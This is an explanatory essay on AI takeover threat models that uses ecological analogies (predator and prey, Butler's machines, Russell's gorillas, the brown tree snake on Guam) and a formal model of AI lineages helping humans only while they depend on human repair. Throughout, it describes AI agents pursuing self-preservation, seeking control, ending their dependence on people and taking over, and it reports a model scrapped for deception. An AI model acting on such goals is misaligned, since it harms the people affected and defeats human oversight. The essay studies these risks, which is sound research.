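# How a powerful AI agent might treat less capable populations, and what ecological analogies suggest

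## The question, the possible outcomes and the ecological terms

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have long asked what would happen to people if they shared the world with a far more capable AI agent whose goals differed from theirs. The agent might kill them, use them, trade with them, avoid them, ignore them or look after them. Nobody has observed such an agent, so much of the reasoning relies on analogies with cases where one population already outmatches another, such as wolves and deer, invasive and native species, farmers and cattle, or humans and gorillas. Ecology supplies the terms for describing these cases, and a good part of the disagreement comes from people choosing different analogies.

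An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting over many steps with little supervision. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if it pursues goals more strongly, knows more and reasons better, or has more affordances, meaning actions open to it. The paper gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

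An agent is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The makers may specify the goal loosely, so that the system does what they specified but not what they wanted. Or the system may learn a goal that makes it behave correctly in training and testing but differently once it is in use. Developers have already encountered misalignment. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive.

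A takeover is an event in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world. Some writers use the word more loosely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines a takeover as the point when AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. It treats misalignment as a separate step with its own probability, so a well-disposed AI could also take over.

### The assumption, and why it does not need hatred

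*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the case for alarm made by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. It argues that AI capability will not stop at the human level, that systems well beyond that level will very likely be goal-directed, and that their goals will very likely be the wrong ones. Critics dispute each of these claims, but the question of how a powerful AI would treat weaker populations assumes all three. It concerns the next step in the argument, that building such a system would be lethal, and ecological comparisons bear mainly on that step.

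The assumption does not require the agent to dislike anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe catastrophes that come from AI systems trying to achieve their goals, without malice. They reason that some subgoals serve almost any final goal. An agent has a reason to preserve itself because it cannot finish its task if it no longer exists, and a reason to seek control over its surroundings because more control lets it do more. People can switch machines off, and they occupy land and use energy. An agent could therefore have reasons to act against them whatever its goal, just as a firm can drain a marsh to build houses without any hostility toward the frogs that live there.

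An AI might also intend to kill people without hating them, because they stand in its way. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which all or almost all people die by whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. Where a state or an individual directs the killing, the AI may be doing what its makers wanted, in which case the problem is human aims rather than misalignment.

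### Six outcomes and three questions about each

The outcomes that writers discuss fall roughly under six heads:

- Extermination: the agent kills all or nearly all people, as a goal, as a precaution or as a by-product.
- Exploitation: it takes people's labour, property or bodies on terms they would refuse if they could.
- Trade: it gives people something in return for what they supply.
- Avoidance: it arranges its affairs so as to stay out of their way.
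- Neglect: it goes about its business and gives their fate no weight.
- Protection: it spends something to keep them alive or well, for their own sake or for its own reasons.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) has a list of outcomes that partly matches this one. It includes killing everyone, which would probably be fairly easy for a superintelligence; enslavement, which would probably be an inefficient way to get work done; and keeping people in a sort of zoo or Garden of Eden, which would take negligible resources. The outcomes can overlap, and one can turn into another. For example, an agent might trade with people for twenty years and then neglect them.

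Each category raises three questions that discussions of AI risk often conflate: whether people survive, whether they live well, and whether they keep control of their future.

The clearest distinction among the outcomes is between whether humans survive and whether they keep control. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats the number of deaths as an open question even if a takeover happens, with an answer that depends on the cause of death. One reader of the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* thought a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff defines survival and control as distinct outcomes. He estimates the probability of extinction separately from the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, and he notes that permanent disempowerment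 counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies from it. His figures for AI control are well above his figures for extinction.

Even a voluntary agreement does not ensure that people live well. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, explains why with two benchmarks. Biologists judge a relation against what each party would have if the other were absent, while bargaining theorists judge a deal against what each party would have if the talks broke down. Suppose people had ten units of some good before AI arrived, and a conflict with AI would leave them with four. They would rationally accept a deal that gave them five, even though that is half of what they had before.

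Control can go while comfort stays. Many pet dogs are in this position.

### The ecologist's table

Ecologists classify relations between two species by how each affects the other. They write a plus where a species gains from the other's presence, a minus where it loses and a zero where the effect is negligible. *A New Classification of Technologies* (2017) applies the same notation to pairs of technologies. In the table below, the first sign shows the effect on the species named first in the example.

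| Relation | Signs | Example | Nearest AI outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | −/− | Lions and hyenas hunt the same antelope | AI and people draw on the same land, energy and work, and people lose out |
| Predation | +/− | A lynx eats a hare | Exploitation that kills |
| Parasitism | +/− | A tapeworm feeds inside a living dog | Exploitation that leaves people alive |
| Mutualism | +/+ | Clownfish and sea anemones live together | Trade |
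| Commensalism | +/0 | Egrets forage among grazing cattle | Protection at negligible cost, with people in the egret's place |
| Amensalism | 0/− | The same cattle trample insects | Neglect that does harm |
| Neutralism | 0/0 | Trout swim past dandelions on the bank | Neglect that does no harm, or successful avoidance |

The clownfish and egret examples come from *Modeling symbiosis by interactions through species carrying capacities* (2010), which defines commensalism as a relation where one organism benefits and the other neither gains nor loses.

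Bengio and colleagues have competition in mind when they argue that AI resembles an invasive species more than a predator. Competition can also lead to avoidance. *Towards a Systematic View on Cybersecurity Ecology* (2015) points out that because each competitor loses by the other's presence, both gain if contact ends.

Predation and parasitism have the same signs. They usually differ in that a parasite feeds on its victim without killing it, though the distinction is sometimes unclear. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a misaligned AI chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. Under some conditions, it takes part of what they produce and leaves them alive to produce more. The paper calls this predation, but a biologist would probably call it parasitism. The choice of word matters because readers expect a predator to kill its victim.

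Mutualism is the hopeful comparison and has the most literature. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) describes people relying on AI for memory, prediction and coordination, while AI relies on people for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. It also warns that such a relationship can become exploitative if one side shifts its burdens onto the other or takes most of the benefit. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) is more doubtful, arguing that a symbiotic, "or perhaps parasitical", relationship between people and a group of AIs would be hard to sustain because people have little to offer an advanced AI.

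Commensalism has no equally well-known AI counterpart. The closest may be the economist Robin Hanson's proposal, as Mohseni summarises it, that people can live on retirement income from what they own if they and AIs accept the same law. The fit is loose because an owner's capital contributes something.

People writing about AI rarely use the word "amensalism", but they often describe the idea. Bengio and colleagues, for example, cite the present mass extinction, in which humans, the stronger species, are unintentionally destroying weaker ones through their ordinary activities. Neutralism requires the two sides to want different things in different places. An AI content with a few data centres might come close to this, but one that kept expanding on Earth would not.

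One limit of the table that matters for the AI case is that its signs don't show the size of an effect. A minus may stand for a slight loss that goes on for a million years or for a quick extinction. Extermination has no row of its own because any relation with a minus can end that way, though most don't.

The signs also measure fitness, roughly survival and reproduction, so they address only the first of the three questions. To apply the idea of mutualism to people, Mohseni has to replace fitness with a measure of how well off each party is. He notes that some biologists class domestication as a mutualism in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. Measured by fitness, chickens have done very well from their relation with people, with more than twenty billion alive at a time. A plus sign for humanity would therefore not establish how people lived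 or who was in charge.

### From Butler's machines to Russell's gorillas

The domestication comparison predates the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, and signed it "Cellarius". He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants, with human use taking the place of natural selection, and that people were therefore building their own successors. In time, he wrote, man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

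Butler's conjecture is that machines will treat people kindly because they cannot do without them. He wrote that people on the whole treat their livestock well because they depend on it, and that machines would depend on people in the same way. Machines would need people to feed and repair them, scrap the dead ones and, above all, build new ones. If mankind vanished, he thought, the machines would be as badly off as the British would be if every other animal in Britain died.

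The letter is half a joke, but Butler saw that the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce themselves. He thought that day very remote, but he also saw that people had every interest in bringing it nearer. In the next paragraph he called for every machine to be destroyed.

A second gap is that a particular AI system may gain nothing by helping people, even while AI as a whole needs them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, start from Butler's sentence and make it conditional. If an AI system's help makes people richer or more numerous, its unhelpful rivals share the benefit without giving anything up. Dependence favours helpful behaviour only if people direct their support towards the systems that have helped them, and only while those systems still need the support. Lo and Zhao add that this may produce too little helpful behaviour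 for people to survive on.

The best-known modern comparison is with gorillas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014) by observing that humans dominate other animals through cleverer brains, not stronger muscles. He argues that humanity's fate would come to depend on a machine superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Gorillas supply almost nothing that people need, so this comparison lacks the mutual need that was Butler's reason for kindness.

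The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the comparison its name, the gorilla problem, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. The problem is whether people can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. It concerns control, which gorillas have lost even though they are not extinct and some live tolerably well.

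The comparison implies only that if one side is far more capable, the weaker side's fate depends on what the stronger side does, not that the stronger side will do any particular thing. Gleiser (2014), a physicist writing about Bostrom's book, noted that people hunt gorillas illegally and also work to preserve them. Human treatment of gorillas fits several rows of the table. A poacher who sells the meat is a predator. A farmer who clears forest for crops harms gorillas without considering them, and a guide who takes tourists to see them has a reason to want more of them.

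Bostrom thinks the outcome, including whether humanity survives, would depend on the superintelligence's goals. He also points out that people have an advantage gorillas never had, because they will design the superintelligence and at least try to choose its goals. Critics such as Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, object to the comparison itself because it portrays helplessness without establishing which abilities would give a machine that kind of power.

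## Predators and prey: when need for the prey protects it

Unlike gorillas, prey animals supply something that the stronger side can't live without, and people often infer that a predator can't wipe out its own food. Bengio and colleagues mention in passing that a predator "cannot hunt its prey to extinction as it needs the prey", as an example of a protection that people might lack against AI. If the claim held in general, an agent that depended on people would have to leave a good number of them alive.

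The best-known support comes from records of trappers' fur sales to the Hudson's Bay Company. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Populations of consumers and consumed populations fluctuate in regular cycles* reports that, in these records, snowshoe hares and lynx in Canada rise and fall in cycles of nine to ten years, with the lynx about two years behind. Neither species disappeared. The standard explanation for the cycles uses a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s.

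### The equations and a worked example

Let N be the number of prey and P the number of predators. The equations give the rate at which each number changes:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = eaNP − mP

The term rN is the growth of the prey population without predators, where r is the growth rate per head. The term aNP is the number of prey killed, where a is the fraction of the prey that one predator catches in a year. Kills rise with both populations because predators and prey meet at random. In the second equation, eaNP is the number of new predators, where e is the number supported by each prey animal eaten, and mP is the number of predators that die, where m is the death rate per head.

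If r = 0.5, a = 0.01, e = 0.1 and m = 0.2 per year, the prey population holds steady when rN equals aNP, which requires r/a = 50 predators. The predator population holds steady when eaNP equals mP, which requires m/(ea) = 200 prey. At this equilibrium, the prey add 100 a year and the predators eat 100, enough to support ten new predators, which replace the ten that die.

Now suppose the predators rise to 60. They eat prey faster than the prey reproduce, so the prey decline. The predators then run short of food, their numbers fall below 50, and the prey recover. In the model, the two populations rise and fall around the balance point indefinitely, and neither reaches zero.

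Suppose instead that the predators have enough other food to hold their number at 60 however scarce the prey become. The prey's growth rate is then 0.5 − 0.01 × 60, or −0.1 a year, and it stays negative because the predators do not decline with the prey. The prey's number halves about every seven years, falling from the original 200 to 25 after about 21 years and to a single animal after a little over 50.

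In a middle case, each predator gets part of its food elsewhere. If that other food supports s new predators per existing predator per year, the prey's balance point becomes (m − s)/(ea). With s at 0.1, half of what the predators need to replace themselves, the balance falls from 200 prey to 100. With s at 0.19 it falls to 10, and at 0.2 it reaches zero. So in this simple model, the number of prey protected by the predators' need for them shrinks in proportion to that need.

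### Predators that ate everything and starved

The equations imply that a fully dependent predator never eats all of its prey. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause tested this with *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria, and *Didinium*, another single-celled animal that eats *Paramecium* and needs a fresh one about every three hours. He put five *Paramecium* in half a cubic centimetre of oat broth and added three *Didinium* two days later. The predators multiplied, ate every *Paramecium* and died. He got the same result each of the many times he repeated the experiment, sometimes in vessels holding hundreds of thousands of animals, and with the predators introduced at different stages of the prey population's growth.

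Gause traced the theory's failure to a behavior of *Didinium* that the equations leave out. *Didinium* keeps dividing when food runs short, and each new individual is smaller. In liquid without prey, three normal *Didinium* became an average of 7.1 small ones within a day, and these could still attack. The number of predators therefore kept rising when it should have fallen according to the theory.

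Gause could keep the prey alive by giving them a refuge. In some tubes he left a sediment where the prey, *Paramecium*, could shelter and the predator, *Didinium*, could not follow. After two days the predators had eaten all the prey in only four of 30 such tubes. In a second batch of 25, examined after six days, the predators had died out in eight and only prey remained. The outcome in any one tube depended on chance because there were few animals. Gause eventually got repeated population cycles without a refuge, but only by adding one predator and one prey animal from outside every third day.

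Huffaker (1958) found much the same with a mite that fed on oranges and a second mite that preyed on it. In most runs he put 20 female prey on a tray of oranges and added two female predators 11 days later. The prey levelled off at between 5,500 and 8,000 without predators, but with them the prey were soon gone and the predators starved. Spacing the oranges further apart delayed this but didn't prevent it. Huffaker then laid a maze of Vaseline between the oranges, which slowed the walking predators, and put up wooden pegs from which the prey could drift away on silk threads. On these trays the two species went through three population cycles in eight months, as the prey died out on one orange and settled on another.

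Later experiments support the importance of slowing the predator down. In *Coexistence in laboratory populations of Paramecium aurelia and its predator Didinium nasutum*, Luckinbill (1973) thickened the liquid so that the two species met less often, and they coexisted for longer. Huffaker and colleagues kept their predator and prey mites coexisting for 490 days in a larger and more complicated habitat, until a disease ended the run. When they tripled the prey's food and changed nothing else, the predators became too numerous for the space and wiped out the prey at the first crash.

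These are small, closed systems, and they probably overstate how often a specialist predator destroys its prey in the wild, where prey have more places to hide and new arrivals can repopulate an empty patch. But they do show that a predator's need for its prey doesn't always protect the prey, even when the predator depends on it completely, as *Didinium* did on *Paramecium*.

### Restraint without foresight, and with it

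In nature, then, prey are protected mostly because hungry predators die or fail to breed and because the last few prey are hard to find. Many predators also switch to a more common species when one becomes rare. None of this requires a predator to consider next year's food. *Didinium* seizes whatever bumps into it rather than hunting. A lynx would gain little by sparing a hare, because another lynx would probably eat it.

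The prey's protection can depend on exact conditions. *Experimental studies on predation* (Huffaker and Kennett, 1956) describes a Californian field study of a mite that preys on a strawberry pest. The predator can survive on honeydew when the pest is scarce, but it can't reproduce without the pest. The plant shelters the last of the pests, and the pest persists. Honeydew keeps the predators alive without adding to their number, so it doesn't have the effect that other food had in the worked example.

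A predator that could plan might do better than this, because it could limit its hunting without having to starve first. It could count its prey and take less than the yearly increase, which in the example means fewer than 100 animals a year from a population of 200.

But foresight helps the prey only if the planner expects to go on needing them and can keep others away. A planner can work out whether it would gain more by taking everything now and moving on to something else. It can also try to end its need for the prey. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI bent on preserving itself would have reason to do this, and they expect a mutually beneficial deal between people and a weaker AI to last only until the AI is capable of a takeover. If several planners share the same prey, each has the lynx's problem, because a rival may take whatever it spares.

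### Predators with other food

A generalist predator can live on several kinds of food, so it does not need any one prey species. The case of 60 predators left unspecified what kept their number up, but a second prey species can do this. If the second species has a growth rate of 0.6 and every other number stays the same, it can sustain 0.6/0.01 = 60 predators. The first species can withstand only 50, so it declines to extinction, even though the two prey species do not compete and the second breeds only a fifth faster.

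Ecologists call this apparent competition, because one prey species seems to have driven out the other. *Persistent prey species in the Lotka–Volterra apparent competition system* contains a general proof, for a model of this family, that predators become more numerous whenever a new prey species establishes itself. *A Mathematical Model Supporting a Hyperpredation Effect in the Apparent Competition* applies the idea to the eastern cottontail, an introduced rabbit. More cottontails feed more foxes, which eat more native hares. The cottontails breed fast enough to survive the losses, but the hares in the simulation go extinct.

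Hyperpredation is the extra killing of secondary prey. According to *An Emerging Infectious Disease Triggering Large-Scale Hyperpredation*, it can begin when the main prey suddenly increases, which raises the number of predators, or when the main prey suddenly collapses, which leaves many hungry predators looking for something else.

The clearest island case is Guam, in the western Pacific. The brown tree snake arrived around 1950, probably hidden in war salvage from the New Guinea area. By the 1960s wildlife officials had noticed that birds were gone from the south of the island, and the losses spread north over the next two decades. *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003), an analysis of surveys from 1976 to 1998, concludes that the snakes severely affected 17 of 18 native bird species. Twelve species, counting introduced ones, had probably stopped breeding on the main island. Declines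 of 90% or more took an average of 8.9 years along the roadside survey routes, but 1.6 years in one 100-hectare patch of forest. Island Conservation (2026) counted two native forest bird species left on the island.

The snake introduced to Guam would have run out of food if it had depended on birds. *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (Savidge, 1987) explains that small reptiles were abundant and made up much of its diet, so it stayed numerous "while exterminating its more vulnerable prey". Figures in *The Disappearance of Guam's Wildlife* (Rodda, Fritts and Chiszar, 1997) show how little it needed the birds. At their peak, the snakes reached about 100 per hectare, roughly four for every bird the forest could have held. Those birds would have weighed at most about 0.8 kilograms per hectare. Lizards measured in the 1990s, in forest where snakes were still present,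 weighed 33.7 kilograms per hectare, around forty times as much.

Other food was only part of the cause. Rodda and colleagues give most weight to Guam's animals not having evolved alongside such a predator. They describe an aviary in which a snake ate three of six small birds asleep on a branch, while the other three stayed where they were. Naive prey are easy to catch, so a is large in the equations and the prey can withstand fewer predators. The birds that survived longest were mainly those that could nest and roost in refuges where snakes were uncommon. Several of the remaining refuges were concrete or metal structures in towns.

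Generalists don't always do this much damage. *The roles and impacts of human hunter-gatherers* reports simulations that added an omnivore to about 100 marine food webs, averaging 41 species each. The omnivore could eat almost anything and switched between prey. On average, about four species went extinct when it fed strongly on none of its possible foods, and about eight when it fed strongly on half of them. A generalist that turns to more common prey when one species runs low can give the rare species time to recover. But it switches for convenience, so a rare animal that is easy to catch or valuable gets no such relief.

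### People as predators

Humans are the most extreme generalists, and they can plan. Darimont, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators*, compiled 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that a predator kills in a year. They found that people kill adult prey at median rates up to 14 times those of other predators, and called humanity an unsustainable "super predator". According to Raincoast Conservation Foundation's *The human super predator revealed* (2015), the factor is 14 for fish and nine for large carnivores, but hunters kill land herbivores such as deer at about the same rate as other predators do.

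Fisheries scientists objected to the figure of 14. In Sustainable Fisheries UW's *the unique ecology of human predators*, Ray Hilborn points out that it compares all of humanity with one predator species at a time. Most species that eat a given fish take very little of it, so the median is low even where a few take a great deal. For round sardinella, a small Atlantic fish, the median predator took 1% a year and the top one 71%. Across 223 fish stocks, Hilborn found that fishing killed about half as many adults as natural causes, chiefly predators. This is a sound objection to reading the 14 as humanity's share of the killing, but it doesn't bear on whether people need any particular fish.

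Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023) found in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* that people use 14,663 of 46,755 vertebrate species, and only about 55% of those for food. Many of the rest become pets. This use is considered a threat to 39% of the species people use. When an overexploited species collapses, people switch to others, and the human population does not fall as a lynx population would.

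*Human hunters are no substitute for vanishing apex predators* (Geng, Mammides and colleagues, 2026) describes a local example in south-west China. Rubber growing made villagers richer, and their main motive for hunting changed from subsistence to recreation. They needed the animals less, but some kept hunting them. The study's camera traps recorded about a third more species at sites with wild predators than at sites with hunters. This is weak evidence that the hunters had depleted the wildlife, because sites with neither had hardly more species than the hunters' sites, and wild predators may live where prey are plentiful.

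People also provide the best examples of deliberate restraint. Hilborn cites the sockeye salmon of Bristol Bay in Alaska, where fishers take about two thirds of the returning adults. Managers limit the catch so enough fish reach the spawning grounds, and by his account the fishery has lasted over a century with the stock at record abundance. Darimont and colleagues cite Indigenous communities who harvested Pacific herring for millennia before industrial fishing caused the stocks to collapse. In both cases the harvesters expected to want the fish in future and had rules about who could take how much. The herring were still useful when the industrial fleets arrived, but those fleets could catch other fish.

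### What carries over to AI

An AI agent that needed people would need them for work such as making chips, running power stations and repairing machines. Unlike a lynx, which has to kill a hare to get anything from it, the agent would get nothing from a dead worker. While it needed people's labour, it would have a reason to keep the people it used alive and able to work.

However, the number of prey protected in the worked example fell in proportion to the predators' dependence, and something similar should hold for people. An agent that relied on a few thousand technicians would have this reason to protect only them and whoever supported them. Robots and automated factories would be its alternative to human labour, as lizards were the snakes' alternative to birds on Guam. Dependence also might not stop such an agent from gaining power while it still needed people. Bengio and colleagues note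 that an AI still reliant on human labour could hire people, influence leaders or hack infrastructure.

A predator's need for its prey can also take effect too late to protect it. *Didinium* destroyed its food because the shortage affected the predators only after they had multiplied. An AI with working hardware and a store of spare parts might likewise do lasting harm to the people it relied on before the loss affected it. A careful planner would foresee this and hold back, but it would also see the advantage of no longer needing people. The formal model of an AI that needs human repair makes this dependence explicit. As Butler saw, while need is all that protects people, their safety depends on how soon machines can do without them.

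## AI that needs people: a model of mutual dependence

At present AI needs people for almost everything physical. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra says that independent AI systems would have to run the mines, factories, chip plants and power stations with robots, and keep increasing their own numbers without any human mental or physical labour. To make new chips, they would have to dig up quartz, turn it into silicon and etch it. If a plague killed everyone, she suggests, self-sufficient AI systems would keep the power on and repair whatever broke, which today's systems could not do. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers a self-sufficient AI population plausible within five to ten years.

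Until then, AI will keep needing people, but this may not give AI systems any reason to help them. Butler expected machines that depend on people to be kind to them, and in November 2026 Lo and Zhao built a model to work out when that would happen.

### Copies, shocks and repairs

The model describes a population of AI copies, each running on a fixed amount of computing power. Copies with the same inherited policy, such as those of one company's model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. Lineages whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common, even though nothing in the model plans ahead.

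In each cycle, a copy either puts everything it earns into making more copies or gives up a fraction c of its earnings to do something useful for people, such as public-health work. Lo and Zhao call the second choice "aligned", but "helpful" is clearer because they define it by what the copy does, not by its goals. A lineage's helpful share, f, is the fraction of its copies that help in a given cycle.

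Helping is a loss in an ordinary cycle, but a shock can make up for that loss. A shock comes with probability p in each cycle and hits every copy in the lineage at once. It might be a fault in the software the copies share, an interruption in the supply of power or hardware, or a coordinated shutdown. Many copies can share one point of failure. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026.

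After a shock, a copy leaves successors only if something repairs it. People can repair copies with a capacity hH, and the lineage may be able to do some of the repair without them, with a capacity hA. Both capacities are measured in successors per copy. People try to repair only the copies that have helped them, but they make mistakes, so they repair a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The difference between these probabilities, r = 2s − 1, is 1 if people never make a mistake and 0 if they repair at random.

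The table gives the average number of successors each kind of copy leaves, where m is the number for an unhelpful copy in an ordinary cycle.

| | Shock (probability p) | Ordinary cycle (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | s·hH + hA | m(1 − c) |
| Unhelpful copy | (1 − s)·hH + hA | m |

### Helping as insurance

Suppose that p is 0.02, so a shock comes once every 50 cycles on average, and c is 0.10. People never repair the wrong copy, and the lineage cannot repair itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock and then dies out, because nobody repairs it.

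If every copy helps, people repair them all after the shock, but the lineage loses 10% of its growth in each of the other 49 cycles. It ends the 50 cycles with about 0.6% of the copies it would have had if helping did not slow growth. If only a fifth of the copies help, the lineage loses 2% of its growth in each of those 49 cycles and four fifths of its copies in the shock. It ends with about 7.4%, 13 times as many copies as when every copy helps. If 5% or 50% of the copies help, it ends with about 4%.

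A fifth is the best share under these conditions. Because growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth:

p·ln[(1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH] + (1 − p)·ln[m(1 − c·f)]

Setting the slope of this expression to zero and solving for f gives the favoured share:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

A result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. The term p/c is the insurance value of helping, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the resources helping takes. The next term subtracts for repairs that mistakenly reach unhelpful copies, which get the protection without helping. The last term subtracts for the repairs a lineage can do without people.

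With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the formula gives these helpful shares:

| Accuracy of human repair (s) | No self-repair | hA/hH = 0.05 | hA/hH = 0.1 | hA/hH = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once hA/hH passes about 0.204, the share of helpful copies is zero however well people choose which copies to repair. Even if the lineage has no self-repair, people's accuracy must exceed about 0.855 for the share to be above zero. People who repaired five in six of the helpful copies and one in six of the others would have an accuracy of about 0.833, so they would get no help.

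The limit of 0.204 is far below Cotra's self-sufficiency. A lineage at that limit can save only about a fifth as many copies as people can, so it would suffer badly if people disappeared. But in this model, selection would already have stopped favouring helping them.

Rewards in ordinary cycles can change this. Suppose people also give helpful copies data, hardware or money worth a fraction B of a copy's usual yield, with the same accuracy s. Once r·B is at least c, the rewards at least offset the loss from helping, and selection favours a share of 1. In the worked case, a perfectly targeted reward of 10% would be enough. This is the most hopeful result in the paper, because it holds however good the lineage is at repairing itself. It requires that people still control something that AI systems can use to make more copies.

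### Help that falls short of what people need

A lineage's best share maximises the growth of the lineage, and it may be too small to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao give the human population a growth rate of

g + E[f·b − (1 − f)·d]

where g is the rate without AI, b is the benefit from helpful activity and d is the harm from unhelpful activity. E is people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI copies become more numerous relative to people. Setting the growth rate to zero at the highest possible exposure gives the share that people require:

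f_req = (d − g/E_max)/(b + d)

If exposure has no upper limit, this becomes d/(b + d). In the table's case where people choose perfectly and hA/hH is 0.1, about 10% of copies help. If the AI population can also outgrow the human population without human repairs, people survive in the long run only if helpful activity does them at least about nine times as much good as unhelpful activity does harm. With a lower ratio of good to harm, selection still favours some help, but the human population falls towards zero.

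### How the incentive to help wears away

Many mutualisms in nature depend on conditions like these. Soybean plants feed bacteria that live in nodules on their roots, and the bacteria supply nitrogen in return. The plant gives less oxygen to nodules that supply no nitrogen, which is a form of targeting. When a farmer spreads nitrogen fertiliser, the plant grows fewer nodules because it can get nitrogen elsewhere. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* concludes from ecology that such relationships last only where both sides keep gaining, can choose their partners and can punish a partner that exploits them.

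Self-repair is the AI counterpart of fertiliser. A lineage that helps people gets r·hH/c units of repair for each unit of earnings it gives up, which is ten units in the worked case if hH is 1 and people choose perfectly. If it could get more repair by spending the same earnings on its own repair equipment, selection would move all of the spending there. The helpful share would then drop to zero at once, rather than declining gradually as in the table.

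Growth in AI numbers can have the same effect even if the technology doesn't improve. If people can make only a limited number of repairs, doubling the number of copies halves the repair available to each one. In the case with perfect targeting and hA/hH at 0.1, one doubling raises the ratio to 0.2 and cuts the helpful share from 10% to under 1%. An AI population that can keep growing without human repair eventually loses its helpfulness for good. In a simulation where the population could not keep growing without human repair, shocks kept cutting its numbers back, and helpfulness returned each time. Whether repair runs short in this way depends on the kind of repair, because a software patch fixes every copy at once, while a technician can replace only so many chips in a day.

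People can also undermine the arrangement themselves. Finding out which systems have been helpful takes effort, but everyone enjoys the resulting help, including people who don't check. Lo and Zhao treat this as natural selection between people who check and people who repair at random. The people who check die out if the benefits are fully shared, but checking can survive if checkers keep some extra benefit and enough people already check. With the numbers in the worked case and no self-repair, about 71% of people would have to check, without ever making a mistake, before selection favoured any help.

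Humans probably evolve too slowly for this to matter biologically. But companies and governments face the same temptation to leave the checking to others, and they can start doing so within a few years.

### Three simulated futures

Lo and Zhao also let the two populations change together, and people's repair capacity rises and falls with the number of people. They assume that one repair serves every copy, as a software patch does. In the first two of the three paths they show, a shock comes in a tenth of cycles, helping carries a 20% penalty and people choose with 98% accuracy. The lineage can also do some of its own repairs, and people need a helpful share of 0.32.

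On the first path, the helpful share starts below 0.32, but the human population grows because AI copies are still few relative to people. As it grows, its repairs become worth more to the lineage, so the helpful share rises too, passing 0.32 in the fourth human generation. The formula implies that human repair capacity is by then nearly six times the lineage's own. From that point, both populations grow without limit.

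The second path starts from the same position as the first but has one shock in the first human generation instead of five. AI copies multiply sooner, and the human population starts to decline before the helpful share reaches 0.32. Fewer people means less repair, which weakens the incentive to help and speeds up the decline. The helpful share falls to zero, and the human population falls toward zero while AI keeps growing.

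In this model, people do better when AI breaks down often, because the breakdowns hold AI numbers back while the human population grows. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 random sequences of shocks from the same starting position, and people won the race within ten human generations in 52% of them. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the 52% is not an estimate of humanity's real odds.

On the third path, the lineage cannot repair itself, and people choose with only 80% accuracy. The helpful share is 0.20, which is too low, so people decline as AI spreads. As people decline, they repair less, so each shock destroys more of the AI population until it collapses too. With little AI left to harm them, people recover, and then AI grows again. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, AI without self-repair cannot drive the human population to zero, even when it doesn't help enough.

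The proof is less reassuring than it seems, because it treats population as a quantity that can shrink indefinitely without reaching zero. The predator–prey equations have the same property, but in Gause's experiment *Didinium* ate every *Paramecium* in the tube. A human population reduced to a few scattered groups might die out before the AI's failure allowed it to recover.

### How much rests on the assumptions

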